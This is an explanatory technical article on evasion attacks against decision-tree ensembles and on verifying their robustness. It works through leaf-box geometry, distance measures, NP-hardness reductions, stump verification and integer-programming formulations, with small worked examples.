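# Evasion attacks on decision trees and tree ensembles, and how robustness to them is verified

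## How tree ensembles classify and what an evasion attack looks for

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by a sequence of tests, each comparing one measurement with a fixed threshold. A tree ensemble combines many trees by adding their outputs or counting their votes. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDTs). An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. Researchers study how small such a change can be and whether a defender can prove that no change below a certain size will work.

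Much of the routine classification in finance and computer security uses tree ensembles. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported AI use cases, compared with 10% for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A third of the firms used AI of some kind to detect fraud, and lenders commonly score credit applicants with boosted trees. The malware benchmark *EMBER2024* (2025) includes 14 classifiers, all boosted trees, and its malware detector catches 94.48% of malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Zaro (2026) writes in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* that tree ensembles are still the strongest and most common choice for detecting intrusions from summary statistics of network connections.

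In all of these settings, someone gains from a wrong answer. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph posed the evasion problem for tree ensembles in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), which first circulated in 2015. Their example was a spammer who looks for easy edits that get a message past a filter. They knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to find malicious PDF files that escape detection.

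### From thresholds to a score

Each internal node of a tree tests whether xj ≤ τ, where xj is one feature (one of the numbers that describe the input) and τ is a threshold set during training. An input goes to the left child if it passes the test and to the right child otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Some trees test weighted combinations of several features at once, but Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles rarely include them, partly because they take more computation to build.

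With two classes, the ensemble's score is the sum of the leaf values that the input reaches in its K trees:

f(x) = f1(x) + f2(x) + … + fK(x)

The ensemble predicts the positive class (for example, "fraud") if the score is above zero and the negative class otherwise. Ensembles for more than two classes usually compute a separate score for each class, but most attack and verification methods start from the two-class case.

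Random forests and GBDTs build their trees differently. A forest grows its trees independently, with some randomness in each, and then averages them so that some of their individual errors cancel. In the original 2001 method, every tree cast one vote. *Ensemble methods*, the guide from the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes averaging the trees' probabilities instead. Both versions classify by the sign of a sum. An average of K probabilities exceeds 1/2 exactly when the sum of (pk − 1/2) exceeds zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every leaf turns the average into a score.

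Boosting builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain in the sum of the earlier ones. A GBDT obtains a probability by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps zero to 1/2, to the sum of the leaf values (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024, *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*). The sign of the sum therefore decides the class here too. The two kinds of ensemble can have quite different structures. Kantchelian and colleagues trained both to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 1,000 trees with a depth of 4 for the boosted model and 80 trees up to 22 levels deep for the forest. But because the sign of a sum decides the class in both, a method that attacks or verifies a sum of trees works on either.

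### Leaf boxes and leaf tuples

Three very small trees on two features, x1 and x2, are enough to show the whole problem:

- Tree 1 gives −1 if x1 ≤ 5, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if x2 ≤ 3, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −0.5 if x1 ≤ 7, and +2 otherwise.

The attacker wants to alter the input (4, 2), called the victim. It reaches the left leaf of every tree, so its score is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 and its class is negative.

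*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) describes each leaf by its box, the set of inputs that reach that leaf. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test on the path to a leaf narrows the interval for one feature. A leaf's box is therefore a product of intervals (l, r], one per feature, with an infinite endpoint wherever no test has set a limit. For instance, the box of Tree 1's left leaf is x1 ≤ 5, with x2 unrestricted.

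A leaf tuple is a choice of one leaf from each tree, and it determines the ensemble's score. Three trees with two leaves each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tuples, but a tuple is valid only if some input reaches all its leaves at once, which requires their boxes to overlap. Two of the eight are invalid, one for each leaf of Tree 2, because they combine the left leaf of Tree 1, which requires x1 ≤ 5, with the right leaf of Tree 3, which requires x1 > 7. One of these invalid tuples has leaf values −1, +1 and +2, which add up to +2, so an attacker who didn't check validity would mistake it for a successful evasion.

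Each of the six valid tuples corresponds to one cell of the plane, and each cell is rectangular because an overlap of boxes is itself a box. The thresholds also give six cells, since a feature with m distinct thresholds has m + 1 intervals. x1 has three intervals (cut at 5 and 7) and x2 has two (cut at 3), which gives 3 × 2 = 6.

### The smallest change that flips the class

To speak of a "small" change one needs a distance. Kantchelian and colleagues work with four, and each favours a different style of attack:

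- L0 distance is the number of features that change. Minimising it gives a few changes of any magnitude.
- L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. It also favours a few features, but it charges for how far each one moves.
- L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which favours small movements across more features.
- L∞ distance is the largest single change. Once one feature has moved by some amount, all the others can move as far at no extra cost.

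The L∞ distance is useless for yes-or-no features, since any change has size 1. L1, L2 and L∞ also depend on the units, so researchers usually rescale the features first. For example, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measure changes in units of standard deviation. All four distances measure changes to the vector of numbers that the model takes as input, but a real attacker has to alter the file or the payment from which those numbers come.

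The minimal adversarial perturbation, r*, is the size of the smallest change δ that flips the prediction for a given input, usually one that the model classifies correctly to begin with:

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ class(x)

Every point in a cell has the same class, so the attack only needs to consider the point in each cell nearest to the victim, not the infinitely many others. If a cell spans the interval (l, r] on some feature, the victim's value x must move by x − r if it lies above the interval, by l − x if it lies below, and not at all if it lies inside. The chosen distance combines these gaps across features. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses this to turn the attack into a discrete search for the valid leaf tuple of the other class whose cell lies closest to the victim.

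For the three trees and the victim (4, 2), the full list is short.

| Cell | Leaf values (Trees 1, 2, 3) | Score | Class | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 3 (victim) | −1, −1, −0.5 | −2.5 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 ≤ 3 | +1, −1, −0.5 | −0.5 | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 3 | +1, −1, +2 | +2 | positive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x1 ≤ 5, x2 > 3 | −1, +1, −0.5 | −0.5 | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
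| 5 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 > 3 | +1, +1, −0.5 | +1.5 | positive | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| x1 > 7, x2 > 3 | +1, +1, +2 | +4 | positive | 2 | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |

Three cells flip the class, and which one is closest depends on how distance is measured. Moving x1 just past 7 changes only one feature, so it is the smallest change under L0, but the distance is 3 under L1, L2 and L∞. Moving x1 just past 5 and x2 just past 3 changes two features, but the distance is only 2 under L1, 1.41 under L2 and 1 under L∞. A fraudster who can falsify one field of a form would take the first route, while one who can change every field slightly would take the second.

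There is no smallest number greater than 5, so an attack can get arbitrarily close to the L1, L2 and L∞ distances in the table but cannot reach them. Strictly speaking, each distance is an infimum rather than a minimum. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by stepping 0.0001 past the threshold.

Such a table is too big to write out for a large ensemble. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16^100 leaf tuples, about 10^120. Many of those are invalid, but computing r* exactly is still NP-hard in general, so most methods settle for a bound on it. Any successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, finding that (7.1, 2) flips the class shows that r* is at most 3.1 under L∞. This is far above the true value of 1, and it gives a defender no assurance. A proof that no input within distance 0.8 changes the class gives a lower bound of 0.8, which is a guarantee. Verification often takes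 the form of a yes-or-no question: does any input within a radius ε of the example change the prediction? Chen and colleagues point out that a procedure that always answers this correctly can also be used to find r*, by binary search over ε.

### Why gradients do not help

The standard attacks on neural networks use the gradient of the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the error changes with each feature and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps. Both need a nonzero gradient, which a tree ensemble does not have. Its score is constant inside each cell, so the gradient there is zero, and the score jumps at each threshold, so the gradient does not exist there. In the example, moving x1 from 4 to 4.01, or even to 4.9, leaves the score at exactly −2.5, so these scores don't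 reveal that the score changes just beyond 5.

The lack of a useful gradient does not make a tree ensemble safe, because an attacker who can find another way out of the input's current cell doesn't need one. *Soft Learning* (2026) includes a theorem on the "partial adversarial immunity" of a classifier built partly from trees and other piecewise-constant models. The theorem assumes that the perturbed input stays in the same cell, whereas an evasion attack tries to move it to a different one.

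Rajhans and Khawarev measured how misleading the flatness can be. They attacked a boosted-tree detector of phishing web addresses with two methods that query the model for its score. ZOO estimates the gradient from tiny test steps, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. Averaged over perturbation sizes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations, the detector's accuracy was about 0.98 under ZOO, practically the same as with no attack, and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO had 980 queries per input at each perturbation size, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Raising ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference, which suggests that it failed because of the flat surface rather than too few steps. These are single runs on 300 test examples, but such a large gap between the two attacks is unlikely to be noise. ZOO did slightly better against a random forest on the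 same data, where the model's average accuracy was 0.915. They attribute this to the smoother boundaries that averaging many trees produces.

A search that moves each feature by a large fixed amount can skip over an interval in which the class would have changed. Zaro guarded against this by trying values just below and just above the thresholds within reach. This made little difference on Zaro's intrusion detectors. At a budget of 0.2, the random forest still caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, compared with 99.8% under the fixed-step search.

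### What the attacker can see

The search also depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit inputs and receive predictions. It places a range of gray-box attackers in between, who might know how the features are computed but not the model's parameters. Work on tree ensembles further divides black-box attackers into score-based attackers, who receive the numerical score or a probability, and hard-label attackers, who receive only the predicted class.

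In the three-tree example, a white-box attacker reads the thresholds 3, 5 and 7 from the model and can compute the table. A score-based attacker who tries (5.1, 2) sees the score rise from −2.5 to −0.5, so they know the move helped and may then think of raising x2 as well. A hard-label attacker who tries the same point still gets "negative", and gets the same label for (4, 3.1). The best L∞ attack combines these two changes, but a hard-label attacker who tries them separately can't tell that either one helps.

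For this reason, hard-label attacks commonly start from an input that already has the wrong class and shrink the change, moving along the boundary between the classes. Suppose such an attack starts just past x1 = 7 with x2 = 2, at an L1 distance of 3 from the victim. A closer input with the wrong class lies near (5, 3), at a distance of 2. To get there along the boundary, the attack must first go up to the corner at (7, 3), where the distance is 4. If it accepts only steps that shorten the change, it never leaves its starting point. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a similar trap with three trees, which is why they search over leaves instead of points in the input space.

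## Which versions of the problem are easy and which are NP-hard

Computing r* is easy for a single tree and NP-hard for tree ensembles in general. For restricted kinds of ensemble, the difficulty depends on the number of trees, their depth and the distance the attacker minimises.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP). For tree ensembles, the question "does any input within ε of this example change the class?" is in NP because the altered input is a proof that anyone can check by running the model on it.

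### A single tree

In a single tree, each leaf has one box and one class, so there are no combinations of leaves to consider. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues computes every leaf's box, measures the distance from the victim to each box of another class, and keeps the smallest distance. For a tree with n nodes and d features, this takes O(nd) time, meaning at most proportional to n × d, because each box has d intervals.

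Suppose a tree first tests whether x1 ≤ 5. If so, it labels the input negative when x2 ≤ 6 and positive otherwise. If not, it labels the input positive when x2 ≤ 3 and negative otherwise. The victim (4, 2) is therefore negative. One positive leaf has the box x1 ≤ 5, x2 > 6, at an L∞ distance of 4 from the victim. The other has the box x1 > 5, x2 ≤ 3, at a distance of 1, so r* is 1.

The O(nd) version repeats much of its work, since a child's box differs from its parent's on only one feature. Chen and colleagues also give an O(n) version, which traverses the tree while tracking a single number p, the largest change that the path so far requires. At each node it narrows the interval for the tested feature and raises p if the victim now lies farther than p outside that interval. At a leaf of another class it compares p with the smallest distance found so far. In the example, p stays at 0 down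 the left branch until it rises to 4 at the positive leaf. Down the right branch it becomes 1 immediately and stays there.

This version is for L∞, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the box method works for every Lp distance. For a finite p above zero, the Lp distance is the p-th root of the sum of |δj|^p, so L1 and L2 are special cases.

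An earlier attack on single trees, from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), does not always find the closest evasion. It starts from the victim's leaf, searches the neighbouring branches for a leaf of another class, and changes the features tested along the way. It is quick and always finds an evasion if the tree has a reachable leaf of another class. But leaves that are close in the tree can be far apart in the input space. In the example, the victim's sibling leaf is the one at distance 4, so the search stops there and misses the evasion at distance 1.

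### Why adding trees makes it hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove hardness with a reduction from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

The reduction turns a list of m clauses into an ensemble of m trees, one per clause. Feature xi stands for variable i, and xi > 0.5 means "true". Each tree tests the variables of its clause one after another. For the clause "x0 or not-x1 or x2" the tree works like this:

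1. If x0 > 0.5, the clause is true and the leaf value is +1. Otherwise go to the next test.
2. If x1 ≤ 0.5, the clause is true and the leaf value is +1. Otherwise go to the next test.
3. If x2 > 0.5, the clause is true and the leaf value is +1. Otherwise the clause is false and the leaf value is −m.

If an assignment makes every clause true, each tree contributes +1 and the score is m. If any clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees add at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

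The hard part in this argument is deciding whether any input has a positive score, so the attacker's problem is NP-complete even when changes of any size are allowed. The defender's task is just as hard. If the original input is zero on every feature and the L∞ radius is 0.6, the attacker can reach every combination of "true" and "false", so proving robustness would mean proving that no combination satisfies all the clauses.

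A real attacker usually has an input of the other class, such as a spam message that once got through, so an evasion is known to exist. Finding a close one is still hard, which can be shown by adding one more tree to the ensemble. This tree tests a new feature z and outputs m² + 1 if z > M and zero otherwise. The clause trees always add up to at least −m², so moving z past M always flips the class. For a negative victim with every feature at zero, r* under L∞ is 0.5 if the clauses can all be true at once and M if they cannot. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of less than 2M of the smallest evasion would therefore solve 3-SAT, and M can be arbitrarily large.

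Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove a related result in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise, for instance to approve a loan. Finding the smallest such change is the same mathematical problem as finding the smallest evasion, so recent hardness results often come from research on explanations. The result covers averaged trees on yes-or-no features, where the goal is to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the squared gap between the model's output and the desired one. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best, for any polynomial p, where n is the total number of nodes. Although this objective is not r* itself, the result likewise means that no fast method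 can be expected to guarantee an approximation factor for every ensemble.

### Small trees, few trees and few changes

The trees in the 3-SAT reduction have three splits each. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that two splits per tree are enough for hardness, even when the trees have equal votes. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices contains a clique of size k, meaning k vertices that are all linked to one another. Each vertex has one of k colours, and no link joins two vertices of the same colour, so a clique can't have more than k members.

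Each vertex becomes a yes-or-no feature, and the victim has every feature off. The ensemble contains three sorts of tree:

- For each pair of vertices without a link, n identical trees vote "no" if both features are on and "yes" otherwise.
- For each vertex, one tree votes "yes" if its feature is on.
- Further trees always vote "no". Their number makes a "yes" majority possible only if every tree for an unlinked pair votes "yes" and so do k of the vertex trees.

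An attacker who switches on two unlinked vertices loses n votes, more than the vertex trees can add. The attack therefore succeeds only if the attacker switches on k vertices that are all linked to each other. The smallest L0 evasion is thus a clique of size k, and finding one is NP-hard.

The reduction also shows how the difficulty grows with the number of changes. An attacker who may change at most k yes-or-no features can try every set of k or fewer. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five. For any fixed k the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows with k. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

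Limiting the number of trees makes the problem easier in a similar way. Two trees can be merged into one by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first and labelling each new leaf with the combined vote. Repeating this for K trees with at most n leaves each gives a single tree with up to n^K leaves, which the single-tree algorithm can then solve. Two trees with 100 leaves each produce at most 10,000 leaves, but ten such trees can produce 10^20. Here too, Ordyniak and colleagues find that K probably has to stay in the exponent. If both the number of trees and their sizes are small, the exponent no longer depends on either. Chen and colleagues derive the n^K bound differently and give a second bound that is polynomial when there are few features.

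*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* by Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extends the L0 results to weighted votes, which cover boosted trees. Finding the smallest evasion is easy for a single tree or a single linear model, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features. It becomes hard with two linear models but stays easy with a few trees. Shrinking the trees doesn't help if there are many of them, so someone who wants a tree ensemble whose smallest evasions are easy to compute should reduce the number of trees before their depth, unless they can reduce the depth to one.

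### Stumps: when the distance decides

A tree of depth one is a stump. It has one split and two leaves, so it cannot represent a clause about several variables, and the 3-SAT argument fails. In a sum of T stumps one can group the stumps by the feature they test, which Wang and colleagues write as

F(x) = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gd(xd)

Suppose the victim's score is positive and the attacker wants to bring it below zero. The score is a sum of functions gj, each a step function of one feature, so its lowest value over all inputs is the sum of the lowest values of the gj. If the attacker can change the input by any amount, it is therefore easy to decide whether an evasion exists. Any remaining difficulty must come from the limit on distance.

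Under L∞, each feature can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker can find the lowest value of each gj within ε of the victim separately and add these values up. Wang and colleagues credit this polynomial-time method to Andriushchenko and Hein (2019).

Under L0, the attacker may change k features by any amount. They compute the largest drop in score that changing each feature can produce, then pick the k features with the largest drops. If the thresholds are already sorted, this takes O(T + d log d) time, where d log d is the time needed to sort the drops.

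Wang and colleagues ran this exact L0 test on ensembles of 20 stumps trained to resist L∞ changes. On a breast-cancer dataset, 95.6% of the test examples were either already misclassified or could be misclassified by changing one feature, and on a diabetes dataset all of them were. The rate was 26.4% for distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s and 4.5% for 1s from 5s. The medical datasets have only 10 and 8 features, compared with 784 pixels in the images, so a single feature can account for much more of the score. Training against L∞ changes gave these models little protection against L0 changes.

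For every p strictly between 0 and infinity, including L1 and L2, the sum of |δj|^p over all features must not exceed ε^p. Changing one feature leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker has to choose which changes are worth making. Wang and colleagues prove that this makes the problem NP-complete, by a reduction from Knapsack. In Knapsack, each item i has a weight wi and a value vi, all positive whole numbers, and the question is whether some set of items has a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D.

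Their written proof is loose about ties. It places a feature exactly on a threshold that it needs to exceed, and it is inconsistent about whether the final score must be below zero or may equal it. Two small adjustments repair it:

- Each item becomes one feature with one stump. The victim is at zero on every feature, and stump i contributes −vi if xi ≤ −wi^(1/p) and nothing otherwise. Landing exactly on the threshold is now enough.
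- A constant of D − 1/2 completes the score. Since the values are whole numbers, the score can never be exactly zero.

The attacker's Lp radius is C^(1/p), which gives a budget of C. Triggering stump i uses up at least wi of it. If the attacker triggers a set of stumps, the score is D − 1/2 minus their total value, which is negative exactly when the set is worth at least D. So an evasion exists if and only if the Knapsack problem has a solution. (For p other than 1 the roots may be irrational, but one can round them safely by setting the budget to C + 1/2, because whole-number weights never add up to anything between C and C + 1.)

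Greedy choices can fail under L1. In one example, three items have weights 3, 2 and 2 and values 5, 3 and 3, with a capacity of 4 and a target of 6. The victim's score is 5.5. The first stump gives both the largest drop in score and the largest drop per unit of distance, but triggering it leaves a score of 0.5 and one unit of budget, which is too little to trigger either of the others. Triggering the second and third stumps uses exactly 4 units and lowers the score to −0.5. Under L0 every item would weigh the same, so taking the most valuable ones would be optimal. Under L∞ the items would not share a budget.

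### A sound approximation for stumps

Knapsack is hard only when the numbers in it are long. If the budget consists of a modest number of equal steps, a dynamic programme solves the problem by filling in a table. Wang and colleagues adapt this idea to verify stumps. Write S(b, j) for the lowest total that the first j features can produce on a budget of b, and c(s, j) for the lowest value that feature j can contribute if the attacker spends s on it. Then

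S(b, j + 1) = min over s between 0 and b of [ S(b − s, j) + c(s, j + 1) ]

Spending can take any real value, so an exact table would be far too large. The approximate version allows only multiples of a small step ν and uses

S(aν, j + 1) = min over t = 1, …, a of [ S((a − t + 1)ν, j) + c(tν, j + 1) ]

The extra +1 makes the method sound. Suppose the budget is 1.0, the step is 0.1, and the real attacker spends 0.35 on one feature and 0.65 on the rest. Rounded up to the grid, these become 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 1.1. The table would leave out this attack without the extra step, which lets it cover everything a real attacker can do and a little more. If the lowest score in the table is still positive, no evasion exists within the radius. Otherwise, the example may be vulnerable or the score may be a result of the rounding, so the method is incomplete. A finer grid reduces this uncertainty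 but takes longer. Wang and colleagues give the running time as O(Pd + T) for P steps, although evaluating the recursion directly takes on the order of P²d operations.

The approximate method lost very little precision in their tests. On five datasets, they compared it under L1 with an exact integer-programming solver, measuring the share of examples that each found misclassified or could not certify. The two shares never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the approximate method was 40 to 120 times faster.

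### What hardness means for trained models

The table summarizes the results so far. In rows with a fixed number, "polynomial" means that the running time has that number in its exponent.

| Model | Distance | Difficulty | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | any Lp | linear in the number of nodes, for a fixed number of features | Chen and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Stumps | L∞ | polynomial | Andriushchenko and Hein |
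| Stumps | L0 | O(T + d log d) | Wang and colleagues |
| Stumps | L1, L2 and all other p between 0 and ∞ | NP-complete | Wang and colleagues |
| Fixed number of trees | L0, L∞ | polynomial | Ordyniak and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Fixed number of features | L∞ | polynomial | Chen and colleagues |
| Any number of trees, fixed number of changes to yes-or-no features | L0 | polynomial | Ordyniak and colleagues |
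| Many trees with two splits each | any | NP-complete | Ordyniak and colleagues |
| Many trees with three splits each | any | NP-complete | Kantchelian and colleagues |

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can be both fast and exact on every ensemble. But the proofs use ensembles constructed to encode logical puzzles, not ones trained for a practical task such as spam filtering. Kantchelian and colleagues remark that models produced by ordinary training may be easy to evade in practice.

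Exact solvers have handled some large ensembles in practice. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) report finding provably smallest changes for large ensembles within seconds. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study the related problem of finding glitches, which are narrow ranges in which raising one feature flips the model's output and then flips it back. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but their solver handled most of the ensembles they tried, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, within a limit of about an hour and a half.

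However, a solver that takes seconds on one ensemble may take hours on another of the same size, and the theory is of little use in predicting which. Artelt and colleagues call for average-case analysis for this reason. Anyone who needs a dependable running time has to accept a bound on r* instead of its exact value or restrict the model, for example to "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are far apart.

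The hardness also affects the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one evasion that is small enough, and can check it by running the model once, whereas a defender has to rule out every evasion within the radius. No short, quickly checkable proof of robustness is known to exist in general. If every robust example had one, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

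## Finding the smallest evasion with integer programming

Computing r* is NP-hard, but a general-purpose solver can often do it for a particular ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the attack into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints on other weighted sums, and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. MILP solvers are mature. Parmentier and Vidal cite a 2012 estimate that progress over the years had cut the effort needed to solve the same problems by a factor of 10^11.

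The program's variables represent only the tests the altered input passes and the leaves it reaches, with no variable for the input itself. This is enough because every input in a cell has the same score.

### Variables and constraints

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the method with a single tree on two features, x0 and x1. The tree's tests have the form x < τ, so a feature value equal to the threshold fails the test.

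- The root tests whether x0 < 2.
- If so, a second node tests whether x0 < 1. Leaf 1 (value −2) takes the inputs that pass and leaf 2 (value +1) those that fail.
- If the root test fails, a third node tests whether x1 < 1. Leaf 3 (value −1) takes the inputs that pass and leaf 4 (value +2) those that fail.

(The paper's caption gives leaf 3 the value +1, but its constraints use −1. The solution is the same either way.) The victim is (0, 3), which reaches leaf 1 and has a score of −2.

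Each distinct test gets a binary predicate variable, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Here p0 stands for x0 < 2, p1 for x0 < 1 and p2 for x1 < 1. Trees that contain the same test share its variable, so the test has the same result in each of them.

Predicates on the same feature also have to agree. An input with x0 < 1 necessarily has x0 < 2, so the program includes p1 ≤ p0. For a feature with thresholds τ1 < τ2 < … < τK, the K − 1 ordering constraints are

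p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pK

Each leaf gets a continuous variable between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the input reaches the leaf. The leaf variables of each tree add up to one:

l1 + l2 + l3 + l4 = 1

Two constraints per node link the leaves to the tests. Every input passes through the root, so the root's constraints are equalities:

l1 + l2 = p0 = 1 − (l3 + l4)

The nodes below need inequalities:

l1 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − l2
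l3 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − l4

An input in leaf 1 never reaches the third node, but its x1 may still be above or below 1. For such an input, the inequalities let p2 take either value.

The last constraint requires the class to change. The score is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable, and for a negative victim it must reach zero:

−2·l1 + l2 − l3 + 2·l4 ≥ 0

With more trees, the sum runs over all their leaves. This constraint allows a score of exactly zero, which the classifier still labels negative. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) avoids such ties by requiring a small positive margin.

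Only the predicate variables need to be integers. Once they are all 0 or 1, the constraints at each node on the path down a tree set the variables for all leaves on the wrong side to 0. One leaf remains in each tree, and its variable must equal 1 because the tree's leaf variables add up to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables continuous, so that the solver never spends time trying out values for them.

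Kantchelian and colleagues' constraints relate tests to leaves and don't include feature values, so they also don't need "big-M" constants, a standard device for switching a constraint on and off. *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) gives the example of a feature w between 0 and 10 and a branch that requires w ≤ 5. With M = 15, a program can write this as w ≤ 5 + 15(1 − z), where z is 1 if the input takes the branch. At z = 1 the limit is 5, and at z = 0 it is 20, which has no effect because w is at most 10. But solvers also use fractional values of z on the way to a solution, and at z = 2/3 the limit is already 10, so the constraint no longer restricts w.

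### Distance as a weighted sum of tests

The objective must express the distance through the predicates. Number a feature's K + 1 intervals from 0 to K, left to right. Let Dm be the cost of moving the victim's value to the nearest point of interval m. An input in interval m fails the first m tests and passes the rest, so the feature's cost is

DK + (D0 − D1)·p1 + (D1 − D2)·p2 + … + (DK−1 − DK)·pK

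The terms for the tests that a feature's value passes cancel, leaving only Dm. For L1, Dm is the distance from the victim's value to the interval. For L2 it is the square of that distance, and for L0 it is 0 in the victim's own interval and 1 elsewhere. Minimising the squared L2 distance gives the same evasion as minimising the distance itself, and it lets the program add up the features separately. An attacker can also give larger L0 weights to features that are harder to change.

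In the example, x0 starts at 0 and its intervals have squared costs of 0, 1 and 4. That gives 4 − 3·p0 − p1. The other feature starts at 3 and costs 4 if it has to fall below 1, which gives 4·p2. The objectives are:

| Distance | Objective to minimise |
|---|---|
| L0 | 1 − p1 + p2 |
| L1 | 2 − p0 − p1 + 2·p2 |
| L2, squared | 4 − 3·p0 − p1 + 4·p2 |
| L∞ | b, with 2 − p0 − p1 ≤ b and 2·p2 ≤ b |

Minimizing the L∞ distance requires one additional continuous variable, b, because this distance is the largest change to any feature rather than a sum of changes. One constraint per feature keeps b at least as large as that feature's change, and the solver minimizes b.

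An input that moves up can stop exactly on a threshold, since x0 = 1 already fails the test x0 < 1. An input that moves down must end strictly below the threshold, so it moves an extra 0.0001, a guard value about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. With this extra step, the squared change from lowering x1 from 3 would be 2.0001², but the example uses 4.

With only four leaves, one can solve the squared-L2 program by hand:

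| Leaf | p0, p1, p2 | Score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (victim) | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 4 |

Leaves 2 and 4 flip the class, and leaf 2 is closer. The smallest evasion raises x0 from 0 to 1, so r* is 1. Leaves 2 and 4 tie under L0 because each requires changing one feature.

### Dependencies between features

Features computed from a real file or form often depend on one another, and an attack that ignores this may produce numbers that no real object could have. A field with K possible values, for example, commonly becomes K yes-or-no features of which exactly one is on. If pi stands for xi < 0.5 ("feature i is off"), Kantchelian and colleagues enforce this with one more constraint:

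p1 + p2 + … + pK = K − 1

An ordering between two numerical features, such as minimum ≤ mean, is harder to enforce. Constraints on the predicates can exclude cells where the order is impossible, for instance by requiring that any input with a mean below 5 also has a minimum below 5. But even in a cell that allows the order, the point nearest to the victim may violate it. The distance to the nearest valid point then depends on the feature values themselves, so the program needs variables for them.

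Zaro solved the exact problem for intrusion detectors with several such restrictions. Only the features under the attacker's control could change, whole-number features stayed whole, and the minimum, mean and maximum of a measurement kept their order. The test covered up to 200 network connections per attack type in each of five runs, with budgets of 0.2 and 0.5. It confirmed that the ensembles were robust within these limits, more so than Zaro had expected, and that the earlier heuristic searches had not simply missed combinations of changes.

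### How solvers search, and why the relaxed bound is weak

MILP solvers typically use branch and bound. They first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. If a predicate comes out fractional, they split the problem into two copies, one with the predicate set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. They discard any copy whose relaxed minimum is no smaller than the smallest evasion found so far.

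In the example, the true L1 distance is 1, but the relaxed program reaches 4/7. It sets p0 and p1 to 5/7 and p2 to 0, and spreads the input over leaf 1 (3/7), leaf 2 (2/7) and leaf 4 (2/7). This gives a score of exactly zero, but no real input can be split between leaves. The solver can then branch on p1. Setting p1 to 1 forces the input into leaf 1, where the score is −2, so that branch has no solution. Setting p1 to 0 rules out leaf 1 and gives leaf 2 at a distance of 1, which ends the search.

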